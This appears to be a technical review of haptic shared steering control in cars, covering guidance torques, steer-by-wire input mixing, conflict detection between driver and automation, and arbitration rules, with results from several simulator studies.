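The human-compatible reference is the path that the controller follows, together with the steering angles needed to drive it. It determines where on the road the wheel feels neutral to the driver, so the path should be one that a person might choose. Many drivers cut the inside of a bend or swing wide before it, and a controller that keeps to the centreline will push against them even when they are driving well.

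The strength of haptic feedback determines how firmly the motor corrects the car once it has left that path. In the version that Scholtens and colleagues built, the torque depends on how far the car is from the path and how far its heading differs from the path's:

feedback torque = feedback gain × (position gain × sideways error + heading gain × heading error)

A gain is a multiplier. Drivers feel this torque only when they stray from the path, as a pull back toward it.

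The level of haptic support is help that does not depend on any error. The controller takes the steering angle that the reference path needs at that point and multiplies it by another gain. As a car enters a left-hand bend exactly on the path, the driver feels the wheel begin to turn left, although there is nothing to correct. With feedback alone, she would feel the controller act only after she had drifted off the path.

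The level of haptic authority is the stiffness of the wheel around the controller's target angle, and it determines how much effort the driver needs to steer away from that angle.

The three torques are easiest to tell apart when the driver disagrees with the controller. If she turns the wheel 5 degrees further left than the path requires halfway round the bend, the support torque stays the same, because it depends only on the path. The torque from the authority setting rises at once, because the wheel has moved away from the controller's angle. The feedback torque builds up more slowly, as the car itself moves off the path. A designer can therefore give plenty of help in bends and still leave the wheel easy to turn.

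### Tests of the Delft architecture

Scholtens and colleagues tested the idea with sixteen people aged 23 to 28 in a fixed-base driving simulator, whose cabin does not move. They drove through ten bends at 24 metres per second, about 86 km/h, with the new controller, with the meshed controller and with no assistance. The reference path came from a driver model fitted to the average manual driving of the same sixteen people.

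Driver and automation torques opposed each other 2.3 times less often with the new controller than with the meshed one. Driver torque with the new controller was 3.2 times lower than with the meshed controller and 2.8 times lower than in manual driving. In right-hand bends, the meshed controller made drivers push harder than they did without assistance. Yet participants did not rate the new controller as significantly more useful or satisfying than either alternative.

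The gains in effort are large for such a small group, but their cause is less clear because the new controller changed the path, added support torque and weakened the feedback all at once. Scholtens and colleagues studied how the forces developed through the bends and attribute most of the improvement to the path and the support torque. This is plausible, but they did not test each change separately. The path also suited these drivers on this road better than it would suit other drivers. The wheel kept its ordinary stiffness throughout, so the experiment did not vary the level of haptic authority and the results cover only three of the four choices.

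Two later studies back the emphasis on support torque. Ghys's master's thesis at Delft, *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control* (2020), compared two support gains and four reference paths: the centreline, each driver's own path, the average path of drivers with a similar style, and the average path of a group with a different style. The higher gain reduced conflicts by up to 87%, and drivers consistently rated it better. Drivers consistently had less conflict with their own path, although some adapted to the average path for their style and did nearly as well. Drivers did not particularly prefer the smoother paths that needed less steering. *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* used a computer simulation of the driver's arms and steering behaviour, and also identified support torque as a main contributor to how well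 driver and controller performed together.

The authority setting, which is the stiffness of the steering wheel, has received less attention. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, found guidelines in the literature for tuning the guidance torques but none for the stiffness, which designers usually keep constant. Stiffness matters most when driver and controller disagree, because it determines how easily the driver can correct the automation.

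### Mixing the inputs in software

In all these designs a mechanical link joins the steering wheel to the front wheels, or the controller behaves as if one did. A steer-by-wire car has no such link. Sensors read the angle of the steering wheel, and software decides how far a motor should turn the front wheels. The software can therefore combine the driver's command with the automation's before either reaches the road. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, write the combination as

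steering command = λ × automation's command + (1 − λ) × driver's command

where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and is the automation's share. If λ is 0.5, the driver asks for 20 degrees and the automation for none, the car steers as if the wheel stood at 10 degrees. Nothing in the formula makes the steering wheel move or push back. The driver holds it at 20 degrees and the car turns half as sharply as she expects.

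The driver can still notice the automation's involvement, but only from how the car moves after the mixed command has taken effect. Zhou, Chai and colleagues, in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, used a fixed half-and-half blend of this kind in a simulator. Drivers learned from a screen and a spoken message that control was shared, but not how the automation was steering at that moment.

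The angle of a mechanically linked steering wheel depends on both the driver's torque and the automation's, so the automation has to separate the two to determine the driver's input. With input mixing, the angle shows only the driver's command if no motor moves the steering wheel. Mixing therefore makes the driver's input easier for the automation to measure, but the driver can tell less about what the automation is doing.

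| | Haptic guidance | Input mixing without force feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What the driver can sense | The direction and strength of the automation's push, if she can tell it from the road's | The movement of the car, after the event |
| What the automation can sense | The joint wheel angle, and the driver's torque if it measures or estimates it | The angle the driver has chosen |
| What happens when they disagree | The driver prevails if she can and does push hard enough | The value of λ decides |

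The bottom row shows who has the final say. Marcano and colleagues observe that the driver has it with a mechanically linked wheel, as long as she applies enough force, whereas in an uncoupled system the automation can have it. If the software sets λ to 1, her steering has no effect, however hard she turns. This could be useful when she is about to make a serious mistake, since the automation could correct the car's course without wrenching the wheel in her hands. But it also leaves her unable to correct the automation when it makes a mistake.

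Abbink and colleagues also object to mixing because a changing λ alters how much the car turns for a given movement of the wheel, a relationship that drivers have learned. They expect this to weaken drivers' understanding of the vehicle and their skill if the automation fails, though nobody had studied such long-term effects when they wrote. Adding forces does not necessarily solve the problem. They describe an aircraft control stick on which the pilot felt the automation's contribution as a disturbance and accepted it by holding the stick in the centre. Pilots could feel the automation acting but would find it hard to judge when and how to disagree, because the stick no longer showed the command that the aircraft received.

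A steer-by-wire car can either mix inputs or guide the driver through torque on the steering wheel. It already needs a motor on the steering wheel to imitate the feel of the road, and Griffiths and Gillespie point out that the same motor can supply the guidance torque. The software can then make the front wheels follow the steering wheel as a mechanical link would. The driver cannot tell from the hardware which method the car uses.

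Vreugdenhil and Barendswaard (2019), in *Complementing Haptic Shared Control With Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, note that the force haptic guidance applies to the wheel conveys only the current steering action, not what the automation will do a few seconds later. A gentle pull to the left might be the start of a lane change or a small correction for the camber of the road. In the motorway journey, the driver who grabs the wheel because a lorry is drifting towards her would feel at once whether the automation was steering away from the lorry or holding its course, but not whether it was about to react.

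*Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* describes a control strategy for a shared steering wheel that lets the driver intervene without deactivating the automation. For example, a driver can steer away from a lorry and then let the automation continue.

### An accelerator that pushes back

The pedals can also apply forces to the driver's foot, although Marcano and colleagues found few studies that used them this way. Abbink and colleagues developed an accelerator pedal that helps the driver follow other cars, as an alternative to adaptive cruise control. Its motor pushes back against the driver's foot as traffic changes, and the pedal stiffens as the car in front gets closer. The driver can ease off in response, or press through the resistance to overtake.

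A motor can turn a steering wheel in either direction, but on an accelerator pedal it can only push the driver's foot back, not press the pedal down for her. A very stiff virtual spring on a steering wheel turns shared control into automatic steering. On an accelerator, it would just prevent her from accelerating, and nobody would be controlling the speed properly. A force-feedback accelerator can therefore give the driver feedback and resist her foot, but to drive the car at a chosen speed, the automation must control the engine and brakes directly.

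The driver can react quickly because she does not have to make a decision first. If she has learned to give way to the pedal, her leg can begin to yield through reflexes and muscle tension before she has thought about the car ahead. Abbink and colleagues report signs of faster responses with the pedal, and also with steering guidance during emergency manoeuvres, where drivers reacted at least 100 milliseconds sooner than without the guidance.

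### Measured effects in routine driving

The most detailed early figures come from a test of the soft virtual spring. Griffiths and Gillespie asked eleven people to follow the centreline of a winding road in a fixed-base simulator at 15 miles per hour (about 24 km/h), with and without the spring. Each five-minute drive had thirty obstacles on the centreline that the automation could not detect, so the driver had to steer round each one against the pull of the motor.

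Between obstacles, the spring reduced the average distance from the centreline by 30%. In a second pair of drives, the screen stayed blank unless the participant pressed a key for a one-second view of the road. With the spring, people needed 29% less viewing time and stayed 41% closer to the centreline. In a third pair, they also had to identify which of three loudspeakers had played a tone. With the spring, their lane keeping improved by 38% and they answered 18 milliseconds faster.

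Lane keeping improved in all three versions, which is the most convincing result. Viewing time also fell substantially, which suggests that drivers could feel part of what they otherwise had to see. The faster reactions are weaker evidence for a lighter mental load. The gain was only 18 milliseconds and disappeared near the obstacles, where the driving was hardest. The statistical test also treated more than 2,000 reactions by eleven people as independent observations.

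The spring also raised the proportion of obstacles that participants hit, from 0.57% to 2.8% in the plain version and from 1.8% to 6.4% when the screen was blank most of the time. Across all eleven people, collisions rose from about two to nine and from about six to 21. These numbers are small, but the increase is easy to explain. The motor was steering towards every obstacle, and a force that helps a driver stay on a path also makes it slightly harder to leave.

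Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) cite several other studies that found better lane keeping and lower workload than in manual driving, generally with larger effects at higher torques. Abbink and colleagues' lane-keeping system, which stiffened the wheel as the car approached the edge of the lane, also reduced control activity, the amount of turning and correcting that the driver does. Some participants still fought the wheel at times because they would have chosen a different path from the automation's.

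In this research, "workload" can mean how often a driver must look and correct, or how much physical effort steering takes. A driver may need to look and correct less often but push harder each time she steers, as drivers did with the meshed controller in right-hand bends. Scholtens and colleagues showed that a better path and some support torque can also reduce the physical effort, at least in bends on the controller's map and for drivers whose habits it already represents.

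Nearly all these comparisons are with manual driving. For a car that can already steer itself, a comparison with automation that does all the steering while the driver watches would be more useful, but Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that experimenters seldom made it. Most studies also assumed that the automation worked perfectly. Abbink and colleagues expected that drivers who could continuously feel the automation's steering through the wheel would keep their skills better and notice its errors sooner, but they had no experimental proof of either effect.

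## What interference is and how it is detected

Griffiths and Gillespie built automation that resisted the driver equally whether she was steering round an obstacle or drifting off course. To respond differently to these two cases, a car has to detect that the driver is working against the automation and then infer why.

### Hoc's account of cooperation

In Jean-Michel Hoc's theory of cooperation, interference is an effect of one party's action or goal on the other's task, whether it hinders or helps. *Towards a cognitive approach to human-machine cooperation in dynamic situations* (Hoc, 2001) deals with settings that, like traffic, keep changing whether or not anyone acts.

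Cooperating parties try to manage this interference, which according to *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation* can concern goals, resources or procedures. The paper draws on air traffic control, where a support system needed the know-how to solve problems alone, the know-how to cooperate, and an organisation that integrated human and machine. Griffiths and Gillespie's virtual spring had only the know-how to solve problems alone. It could follow a road, but the driver had to manage all the interference.

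The theory distinguishes four types of interference, which in a car might look like this:

- **Precondition interference.** One party has to act before the other can proceed. A driver who wants to pull into a gap in the next lane may need the automation to speed up first.
- **Interaction interference.** Each party's task depends on the other's. When the driver steers and adaptive cruise control sets the speed, the safe speed in a bend depends on her line, and the line she can hold depends on the speed.
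- **Mutual control interference.** One party checks the other's work and comments on it or corrects it. A lane-departure warning does this to the driver, and she does it to the automation when she nudges the car away from a lorry.
- **Redundancy interference.** Both parties can do the same task, so something has to settle which of them does it. If a driver relies on the automation to brake for a stopped car that its sensors have missed, nobody brakes.

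Only some interference produces torque at the steering wheel. A driver waiting for the automation to speed up may not touch the wheel at all, so a car that detects interference only through the steering will miss it.

*Cooperation between drivers and automation* applies Hoc's framework to cars and distinguishes positive interference, such as mutual control, from negative interference, or mutual conflict. It suggests that many of the psychological problems of in-car automation come from poor communication between human and machine.

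Two test-track experiments in *Human-machine cooperation in car driving for lateral safety* illustrate the difference. In the first, a device steered the car along the middle of the lane while the driver controlled the speed. The device took bends differently from the drivers, which the researchers counted as negative interference. Drivers also struggled to return to manual control in situations the device could not handle.

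In the second experiment the drivers steered, and the system reacted when the car was more than 60 cm from the lane centre. One version played a noise on the side of the deviation and shook the wheel in no particular direction. The other shook the wheel so that the driver turned it back. When the researchers blocked the drivers' view to make them stray, both versions sometimes helped, and the researchers noticed no harmful effects on cooperation. The directional version affected some drivers much more than others. A system that reacts at a fixed distance can therefore interfere usefully without estimating what the driver intends. But it would react the same way to a driver who moves over by 70 cm to give a cyclist room as to one who has strayed.

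### Disturbance, correction and disagreement

A gust of wind can push a car sideways as hard as a mistaken steering command can. Wind and ruts are disturbances rather than interference because they have no goal and do not respond to the driver. The driver can counter a gust by steering against it until it stops. If she steers against the automation, its controller may detect that the car is moving farther from the target path and push harder.

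A useful correction is interference but not conflict. If a tired driver drifts towards the verge and the motor turns the wheel back, it changes her task and helps her with it. The same torque would hinder her if she were steering towards the verge to avoid debris, so the torque alone is not enough to tell whether the interference is positive or negative.

Disagreement can exist without interference. A driver may prefer the middle lane while the automation keeps to the right, but as long as she accepts this, neither affects the other's task. The disagreement becomes interference when she pulls at the wheel, or when the automation's choice of lane makes her miss her exit.

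### Types of conflict

*Negotiating the Steering Control Authority within Haptic Shared Control Framework* (Izadi, Ghasemi and Karimi Shahri, 2020), from Amir Ghasemi's group, defines four types of conflict between the driver and an automated steering system. Their controller varies the automation's impedance, which is how strongly it resists being moved, and they conclude that this adjustment should depend on the type of conflict. Such a controller would therefore need a detector that identifies the type of conflict as well as its presence.

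Conflicts also occur at different levels of driving. *A hierarchical cooperative control architecture for automated driving systems* distinguishes interference in moment-to-moment control from interference over manoeuvres, and uses motorway merging as its test case. A driver joining a motorway might want to merge behind a lorry while the automation plans to merge in front of it. Both steer left, so the steering shows no conflict, but she wants to slow down while the automation accelerates.

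Comparing the two parties' goals with their torques gives four combinations:

| | Torques in the same direction | Torques in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| **Compatible goals** | Both turn the wheel into a bend | The driver holds back guidance that is slightly too strong |
| **Different goals** | Both steer left, the driver to overtake and the automation to correct a small drift | The driver steers round an obstacle and the automation steers back to the lane centre |

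The Delft theses classify conflicts by measurable properties. Ghys records how long a conflict lasts and how large the opposing torques are. Vreugdenhil (2019), in *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, adds the peak torque and the rotational work done in conflict, which is roughly the torque multiplied by the angle the wheel turns. These measures distinguish a short conflict with high torque from a long one with low torque, but they do not identify the goals behind either.

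### The opposite-sign test

The simplest test for conflict compares the directions of the two torques. If torque to the left is positive and torque to the right is negative, there is a conflict whenever

driver torque × automation torque < 0

If the driver applies 2 Nm to the left while the controller applies 1 Nm to the right, the product of the two torques is −2, which is classed as a conflict. If both apply torque to the left, the product is positive and no conflict is detected. Scholtens and colleagues used this rule to compare their controllers, and also recorded the direction of the driver's torque.

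The rule treats an opposing torque of 0.01 Nm the same as one of 5 Nm, although nobody would notice the smaller one. Ghys therefore added a perception threshold, so the driver's opposing torque must exceed 10% of the largest guidance torque to count as a conflict. If the guidance peaks at 2 Nm, the driver must resist with more than 0.2 Nm. The size of the conflict is the difference between the two signed torques, so opposing torques of 1.5 Nm each produce a conflict of 3 Nm.

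The test can still miss a conflict. In the overtaking example, the driver and the automation both push left until the car has moved far enough to correct the drift. The automation begins to push back only after that, when the driver may already be halfway across the lane marking.

The test can also report a conflict when the driver and the automation agree. Suppose the tyres pull the wheel back with 3 Nm in a long bend and the automation pushes into the bend with 4 Nm. The driver then has to apply 1 Nm in the other direction to hold the wheel at the angle both are aiming for, and the test reports a conflict for the whole bend.

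Ghys found a similar problem in the experimental data. One driver rated a guidance path very highly, but the test showed a high level of conflict on it. Ghys concluded that the definition was incomplete because it sometimes counted the support torque as a source of conflict even though drivers did not experience it as punishing.

Two attempts to fix the definition failed. The first measured the area between the curves of the driver's torque and a rescaled support torque over time. For the same driver, the area in bends was largest for the highly rated path. The second counted driver torque in a bend only if it rose 20% above the steady level just before the bend, but the conflict times for that path remained high. Both attempts used only torque, which may be why neither could distinguish resistance from comfortable cooperation.

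Vreugdenhil's simulator experiment shows how often a driver and the automation can apply opposing torques even when they share a goal. Twenty-six people drove at 24 metres per second, and a two-metre cube sometimes appeared in their lane, either 1.85 or 3.7 seconds ahead. The haptic guidance followed a recorded path round the cube, so both the driver and the automation steered to avoid it. Their torques opposed each other for about half of the measured time after a late appearance and nearly 40% after an early one. Some of this was probably real disagreement over when to swerve and when to return to the lane.

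Vreugdenhil also tested a display of the car's predicted path. With the display, drivers did slightly less work against the guidance but spent slightly more of the time in conflict, so whether the display helped depends on the measure.

Even the share of time in conflict does not reliably show how far apart two goals are. Ghys simulated a driver who cut the inside of bends with guidance that ran wide, then swapped the two paths. The gap between the paths was the same, but with the lower support gain the driver and the guidance were in conflict 27.6% of the time in the first case and only 6.5% in the second. Ghys suggests that a driver may follow guidance more readily if its path needs less steering than her own. Oscillation can also produce conflict when the driver and the guidance have the same goal. When the simulated driver and the guidance both followed the centreline, they were in conflict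 2.4% of the time because the model kept making small steering corrections. When they shared either of the other paths, the figure was below 1%.

### Why the sensor reading is not the driver's torque

The opposite-sign test requires the driver's torque, which cars do not usually measure directly. Many cars with electric power steering have a torque sensor on the steering column below the wheel. It measures the twist of a small bar that connects the upper and lower parts of the steering, and the twist shows how much torque passes between them.

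The steering wheel is above that bar and has inertia of its own. Some of the driver's effort goes into speeding up the wheel, and some goes into overcoming friction above the sensor, so neither part reaches the bar. To recover her torque, the software has to add them back:

driver torque = sensor torque + (wheel inertia × angular acceleration) + (friction coefficient × wheel speed)

Suppose nobody is holding a wheel with an inertia of 0.04 kg m², and the motor, which acts below the sensor, begins to turn it left with an angular acceleration of 25 rad/s². The bar must apply 0.04 × 25 = 1 Nm to accelerate the wheel, so the sensor gives the same reading as it would if a driver were resisting with 1 Nm to the right. If the software treated this reading as driver torque, the opposite-sign test would falsely report a conflict.

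When the driver does act, the error can hide part of her effort. If she jerks the same wheel with 4 Nm and it accelerates at 40 radians per second squared, 1.6 Nm goes to accelerating the wheel. Ignoring friction, the sensor reads only the remaining 2.4 Nm. The more sudden the movement, the smaller the share of her effort the sensor measures.

The correction depends on accurate values for inertia and friction. Ghys remeasured the simulator's steering wheel after the guidance failed to follow its own path even without driver input. The new inertia was 0.0258 kg m² instead of 0.005, and the friction coefficient was nearly four times the earlier value. At 40 radians per second squared, the old inertia gives a correction of 0.2 Nm and the new one about 1.03 Nm, so a torque estimator using the old value would be wrong by about 0.8 Nm before any error in friction. Better figures may be available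 for a production car's steering, but friction can still change with temperature and wear.

Acceleration is also hard to obtain because software usually has to calculate it from changes in the wheel angle, which magnifies small measurement errors. If the angle sensor takes 100 readings a second and one reading is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the wheel can appear to accelerate at about 17 radians per second squared. For the 0.04 kg m² wheel, that error appears as 0.7 Nm of torque that nobody applied.

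Designers can smooth the readings, but this adds a delay. Another method is to use an observer, a program that runs a mathematical model of the steering alongside the real steering. When the wheel moves differently from the model, the observer attributes the difference to the driver and updates its estimate of the driver's torque. This avoids some of the noise, but an error in the model, such as too little friction, makes the torque estimate wrong.

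### Hands, eyes and intentions

Even a perfect torque estimate would not show whether the driver is steering. The weight of an arm, a knee pressing on the wheel, or a bag hanging from the rim can also turn it. A driver who holds the wheel lightly on a straight road may apply almost no torque even though she is ready to act.

A touch sensor in the steering wheel rim helps distinguish deliberate steering from an accidental knock. Most of these sensors measure capacitance, an electrical property that changes when a hand comes close to a conducting layer under the surface. A sensor with several separate zones can also distinguish one hand from two. The sensor measures contact but not force or direction, so it cannot detect a conflict on its own. But if the estimated torque rises just after two hands close round the rim, the driver is more likely to be steering deliberately than to have knocked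 the wheel with a knee.

A camera facing the driver also tracks the direction of her head and eyes, and may show whether she is holding a phone. At 30 frames a second, it takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, but the software usually needs several to tell a glance from a blink. Sunglasses or an arm across the face can interrupt the measurement. A driver can also look straight at a lorry without noticing that it is drifting.

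The automation then has to infer what the driver is trying to do. One method compares her behaviour with a driver model, a set of equations that predicts how a person would steer towards a given goal. The software can run one version of the model for staying in the lane and another for changing lanes, then check which prediction better fits her behaviour.

The calculation can follow the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose that, before the driver does anything, there is a 5% chance that she is about to change lanes. She then applies 2 Nm to the left for 0.3 seconds. If drivers do this before 40% of lane changes but in only 2% of comparable moments of lane keeping, the chance of a lane change rises to 51%:

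(0.05 × 0.40) ÷ (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.51

In this example, drivers check their mirrors before 60% of lane changes and in 10% of other moments, so if she also checks hers, the chance rises to 86%. This assumes that the two signs are related only through the lane change. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a mirror check and a push on the wheel can be more informative together than either is alone.

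The quality of the driver model limits the quality of the result. Like many such models, the one in Ghys's simulations steers by two points. A near point, five metres ahead, shows how far the car has strayed, and a far point is used to anticipate the bend. Changing the weight on each point makes the simulated driver cut bends, run wide or follow the centreline. But the model uses only the curvature at the car's current position, so it treats the road as straight until the bend begins. Real drivers start to position the car about seven seconds before a bend. An intent detector built on this model could mistake that early movement for drifting or the start of a lane change.

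Scholtens and colleagues had a related problem when they fitted a model to average driving. The model matched the drivers' position to within about 4 cm in right-hand bends but only to within 17 cm in left-hand ones. On average, drivers kept about 10 cm to one side of the centreline and also moved about 10 cm towards the outside before each bend. These offsets cancelled out at the start of right-hand bends but totalled 20 cm at the start of left-hand ones, which the model could not reproduce. Errors of this size matter little when the other lane is 3 metres away, but they matter more when software is trying to detect an intention from the first few centimetres of movement.

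### A threshold and its cost

Suppose that a car treats the driver's input as deliberate when her estimated torque stays at or above 3 Nm for 0.3 seconds. These values are illustrative and are not a legal standard. Three events show how the rule works:

- The driver knocks the wheel while reaching for a bottle. The torque reaches 5 Nm but lasts only 0.1 seconds, so the car ignores it.
- She rests a hand on one side of the rim. The torque lasts 5 seconds but is only 1 Nm, so the car ignores that too.
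- She grabs the wheel to avoid a drifting lorry and applies 4 Nm for 0.4 seconds. The car detects a deliberate input after 0.3 seconds.

All three decisions are correct, but the last one takes time. At 130 km/h, the car travels 10.8 metres in 0.3 seconds. If the lorry is moving sideways at half a metre per second, it comes 15 cm closer in that time.

The effect of this delay depends on the steering design. With a mechanically linked wheel, the driver's torque acts on the front wheels from the start, and the car needs the 0.3 seconds only to determine whether the automation should stop resisting. In a steer-by-wire car that gives the automation full control, the driver's movement may have no effect until the car recognises it.

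Changing the rule solves one problem and creates another:

| Rule | Knocked wheel | Resting hand | Evasive grab | Distance before the grab is detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Nm for 0.3 s | Ignored | Ignored | Detected | 10.8 m |
| 3 Nm for 0.1 s | False alarm | Ignored | Detected | 3.6 m |
| 1 Nm for 0.3 s | Ignored | False alarm | Detected | 10.8 m |
| 3 Nm for 0.5 s | Ignored | Ignored | Missed | Never |

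The original rule has little margin. Suppose the software smooths the torque with a common type of filter whose output takes 0.1 seconds to complete about 63% of any sudden change. The smoothed torque then reaches the 3 Nm threshold about 0.14 seconds after the driver grabs the wheel and falls below it at about 0.43 seconds. It stays above the threshold for only 0.29 seconds, so the car fails to detect an evasive manoeuvre that it would have detected without the filter.

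A designer can shorten the wait in some cases by combining sensors. The car might accept 3 Nm after 0.1 seconds if both hands have just closed round the rim and the driver is looking ahead, and otherwise wait 0.3 seconds. The knock would no longer cause a false alarm, because the driver is looking at the bottle and has at most one hand on the wheel. However, a driver who looks up from her phone and grabs the wheel with one hand would wait the full 0.3 seconds, although her need may be just as urgent.

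The car can also assess interference by degree. *Human-Machine Shared Driving Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles Using Level of Cooperativeness* proposes a graded measure of how well the driver and the automation are working together, and uses it with the driver's workload to set the haptic authority. A graded measure lets the automation start yielding before it has confirmed a conflict, but the steering may feel inconsistent if the estimate keeps changing.

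### Accuracy and delay

In the Delft studies, Scholtens and colleagues, Ghys, and Vreugdenhil applied their definitions of conflict to simulator data to compare controllers. Their results show how often the torques met a definition, but not how well a car could detect a conflict while it is happening. That would also require knowing how often the definition matched the driver's intention and how soon a car could have recognised the conflict. Ghys's threshold also depends on the largest guidance torque, which an analyst can look up after a drive but a car would need as a preset value.

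A useful test of a detector would measure how many deliberate inputs it recognised, how many false alarms it produced per hour and how long each detection took. A single accuracy percentage can obscure all three. Suppose a detector classifies each second of driving separately and is right 99% of the time, whether or not the driver is trying to intervene. In an hour with one real intervention, it will probably detect the intervention but also raise about 36 false alarms. If the automation gave up the steering each time, the driver would have to take over about every 100 seconds.

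Detection delay also needs a clear starting point. A detector may react 0.1 seconds after the estimated torque crosses a threshold, but the driver began to push before that, and the filter added lag. Counting from the first movement of the driver's hands gives a longer delay, which determines how far the car has travelled by the time the detector reacts.

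## Resolving a conflict between driver and automation

Once a car has detected that the driver and the automation are steering against each other, something has to settle where the car goes. Arbitration is the rule or process that does this. Many versions of it fit the blending formula that Marcano and colleagues use, written here with the driver's share, α (alpha), instead of the automation's share, λ:

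u = α × u_driver + (1 − α) × u_automation

Here u is the steering command the car carries out. This alpha is unrelated to the one Lu and colleagues use for monitoring.

In a steer-by-wire car, the software can set α directly. On a mechanically linked wheel, α depends on the stiffness of the driver's arms, K_d, and that of the automation's virtual spring, Kₐ:

α = K_d ÷ (K_d + Kₐ)

Four common rules differ in how they set α:

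| Rule | How it sets the driver's share |
|---|---|
| Switch-off | α jumps from 0 to 1 when her torque crosses a threshold or she presses a button |
| Fixed stiffness | Kₐ stays constant, and she changes α by tensing or relaxing her arms |
| Adaptive stiffness | The software changes Kₐ with the risk or with her behaviour |
| Game | α depends on how much each party gains by steering harder and what the effort costs it |

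Blending works badly when the two commands are sensible alternatives. Suppose the driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle ahead while the automation steers 10 degrees right. With α at 0.5, the commands average to zero and the car drives straight into the obstacle.

### Switching the automation off

The simplest rule is to give the driver full control as soon as she resists. *Pairdriver Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving* (Shoji, Nakade and colleagues, 2023) reports that lane centring at Levels 1 and 2 typically switches off when the driver opposes it with more than a set torque. Because these systems steer with little force, the threshold can be low and the handover feels smooth.

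The driver always prevails under this rule, but she may take over more of the steering than she intended. If she moves half a metre away from a lorry, she needs only a small correction, yet the automation switches off and she has to do all the steering until it is on again. If she doesn't notice that it has switched off, nobody is steering.

Two consumer-testing programmes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States and Euro NCAP in Europe, rate Level 2 systems partly on how they respond when the driver steers. Both favour lane centring that lets the driver adjust the car's position and then continues. They reason that a system that cancels itself at each correction discourages drivers from steering at all. However, their ratings do not measure how attentive drivers stay over months of use. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated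 driving* also links abrupt switching to drivers' misuse and disengagement, but presents the link as an assumption.

### Why an angle controller resists the driver

In manual driving, the power-steering motor adds to the driver's torque, but in automated driving it turns the steering to a commanded angle and holds it there despite ruts and gusts. The controller responds to any difference between the commanded and actual angles. A driver who pulls on the wheel creates a difference just as a rut does, so the controller acts to cancel her input as it would any other disturbance.

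With a simple virtual spring, she could hold the wheel off target with a constant force. Many angle controllers also respond to the error that has accumulated over time:

motor command = k_p × error + k_i × accumulated error

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving simulator whose automation steered with a proportional-integral controller. When the automation shared the wheel with the driver, the integral gain k_i was twice the proportional gain k_p. If the driver held the wheel a constant few degrees from a fixed target, the motor command would double after half a second and triple after a full second. The software reduced this buildup by replanning its path from the actual wheel angle every 0.3 seconds, so the target could move towards the driver's course.

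Shoji and colleagues, who work for the Japanese steering supplier JTEKT, keep the angle controller but change its target. A software model of the power steering takes the driver's measured torque and calculates how far it would turn the steering. The controller then follows the sum of two angles:

target angle = automation's angle + angle produced by the driver's torque

The driver's push is now part of the command, so the motor helps carry it out. If a gust pushes the front wheels aside, that is still an error, and the motor corrects it.

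The model also determines what the driver feels. A virtual spring and damper connect the modelled steering to the automation's angle, producing a pull much like ordinary haptic guidance. This lets a designer make the wheel easy to turn without making the automation follow its own path less precisely.

The driver's and the automation's commands both carry full weight here, so no α divides control between them. JTEKT adds a selector that can fade out either command, for example to give the automation immediate priority in an emergency. Another part of the system has to decide when to use the selector.

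The published evidence is a recording from one test car on a winding road. The driver steers around roadworks for about six seconds while a small torque pulls back towards the automation's path, which the car follows closely before and after. The recording shows that the mechanism can work in a real car, but it doesn't test a group of drivers or compare the mechanism with another system. The automatic return can also be dangerous, because if the driver lets go beside the roadworks, the torque steers the car back to the original path, which may lead into them. Shoji and colleagues leave it to the path-planning software to make the return safe.

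### Button, automatic takeover or shared wheel

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared three ways of deciding who steers when either the driver or the automation can miss an obstacle. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at a fixed 10 metres per second, with ten obstacles on the centreline in each run. Each obstacle appeared 40 metres ahead, four seconds before the vehicle would reach it. The researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and two others from the automation. The participants knew this, but not which obstacles were hidden.

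With button takeover, the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel. With automation-initiated takeover, the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision, steered round the obstacle and switched off again. With haptic shared control, both acted on the wheel throughout, and the driver could overpower the motor. These are the collisions:

| | Both could detect the obstacle | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the automation | All obstacles |
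|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button takeover | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Automation-initiated takeover | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |

When driving alone, the participants and the automation each hit the fifth of the obstacles that was hidden from them and avoided the rest. All three schemes had lower collision rates, but sharing control also caused nine collisions with obstacles that both parties could detect and either would have avoided alone.

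The 19 collisions under automation-initiated takeover occurred because drivers often would not let go of the wheel when the automation tried to steer around an obstacle they could not see. The number of collisions differed significantly between schemes only in this fault condition. Across all obstacles, the effect of the scheme was not significant (p = 0.398), so the difference between six collisions with haptic shared control and ten with the button could easily be chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that steer-by-wire could change the result for automation-initiated takeover, because the automation could turn the front wheels without moving the steering wheel.

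Drivers who had to press the button rarely hit an obstacle that the automation had missed, but they reacted late. On average they left the centreline 8.3 metres before the obstacles they avoided, compared with 11.0 metres when they were already steering, a difference of about a quarter of a second at that speed. They also swerved wider. Results for haptic shared control fell between the two on both measures.

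The automation missed one obstacle in five, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A driver on a motorway might go months without such a failure and would probably take longer to press the button. The researchers also suspect that they made the shared automation too strong, which may have impaired drivers' responses when it missed an obstacle.

### Stiffness that follows the risk

A designer who fixes the stiffness has to choose one compromise for every situation. Designers can still avoid some conflict without changing the stiffness. In the simulator experiment in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, more support torque in bends reduced conflict torque by 70% and steering effort by 81%. This helps when the driver and automation are following similar paths, but it cannot resolve the conflict when their paths differ substantially.

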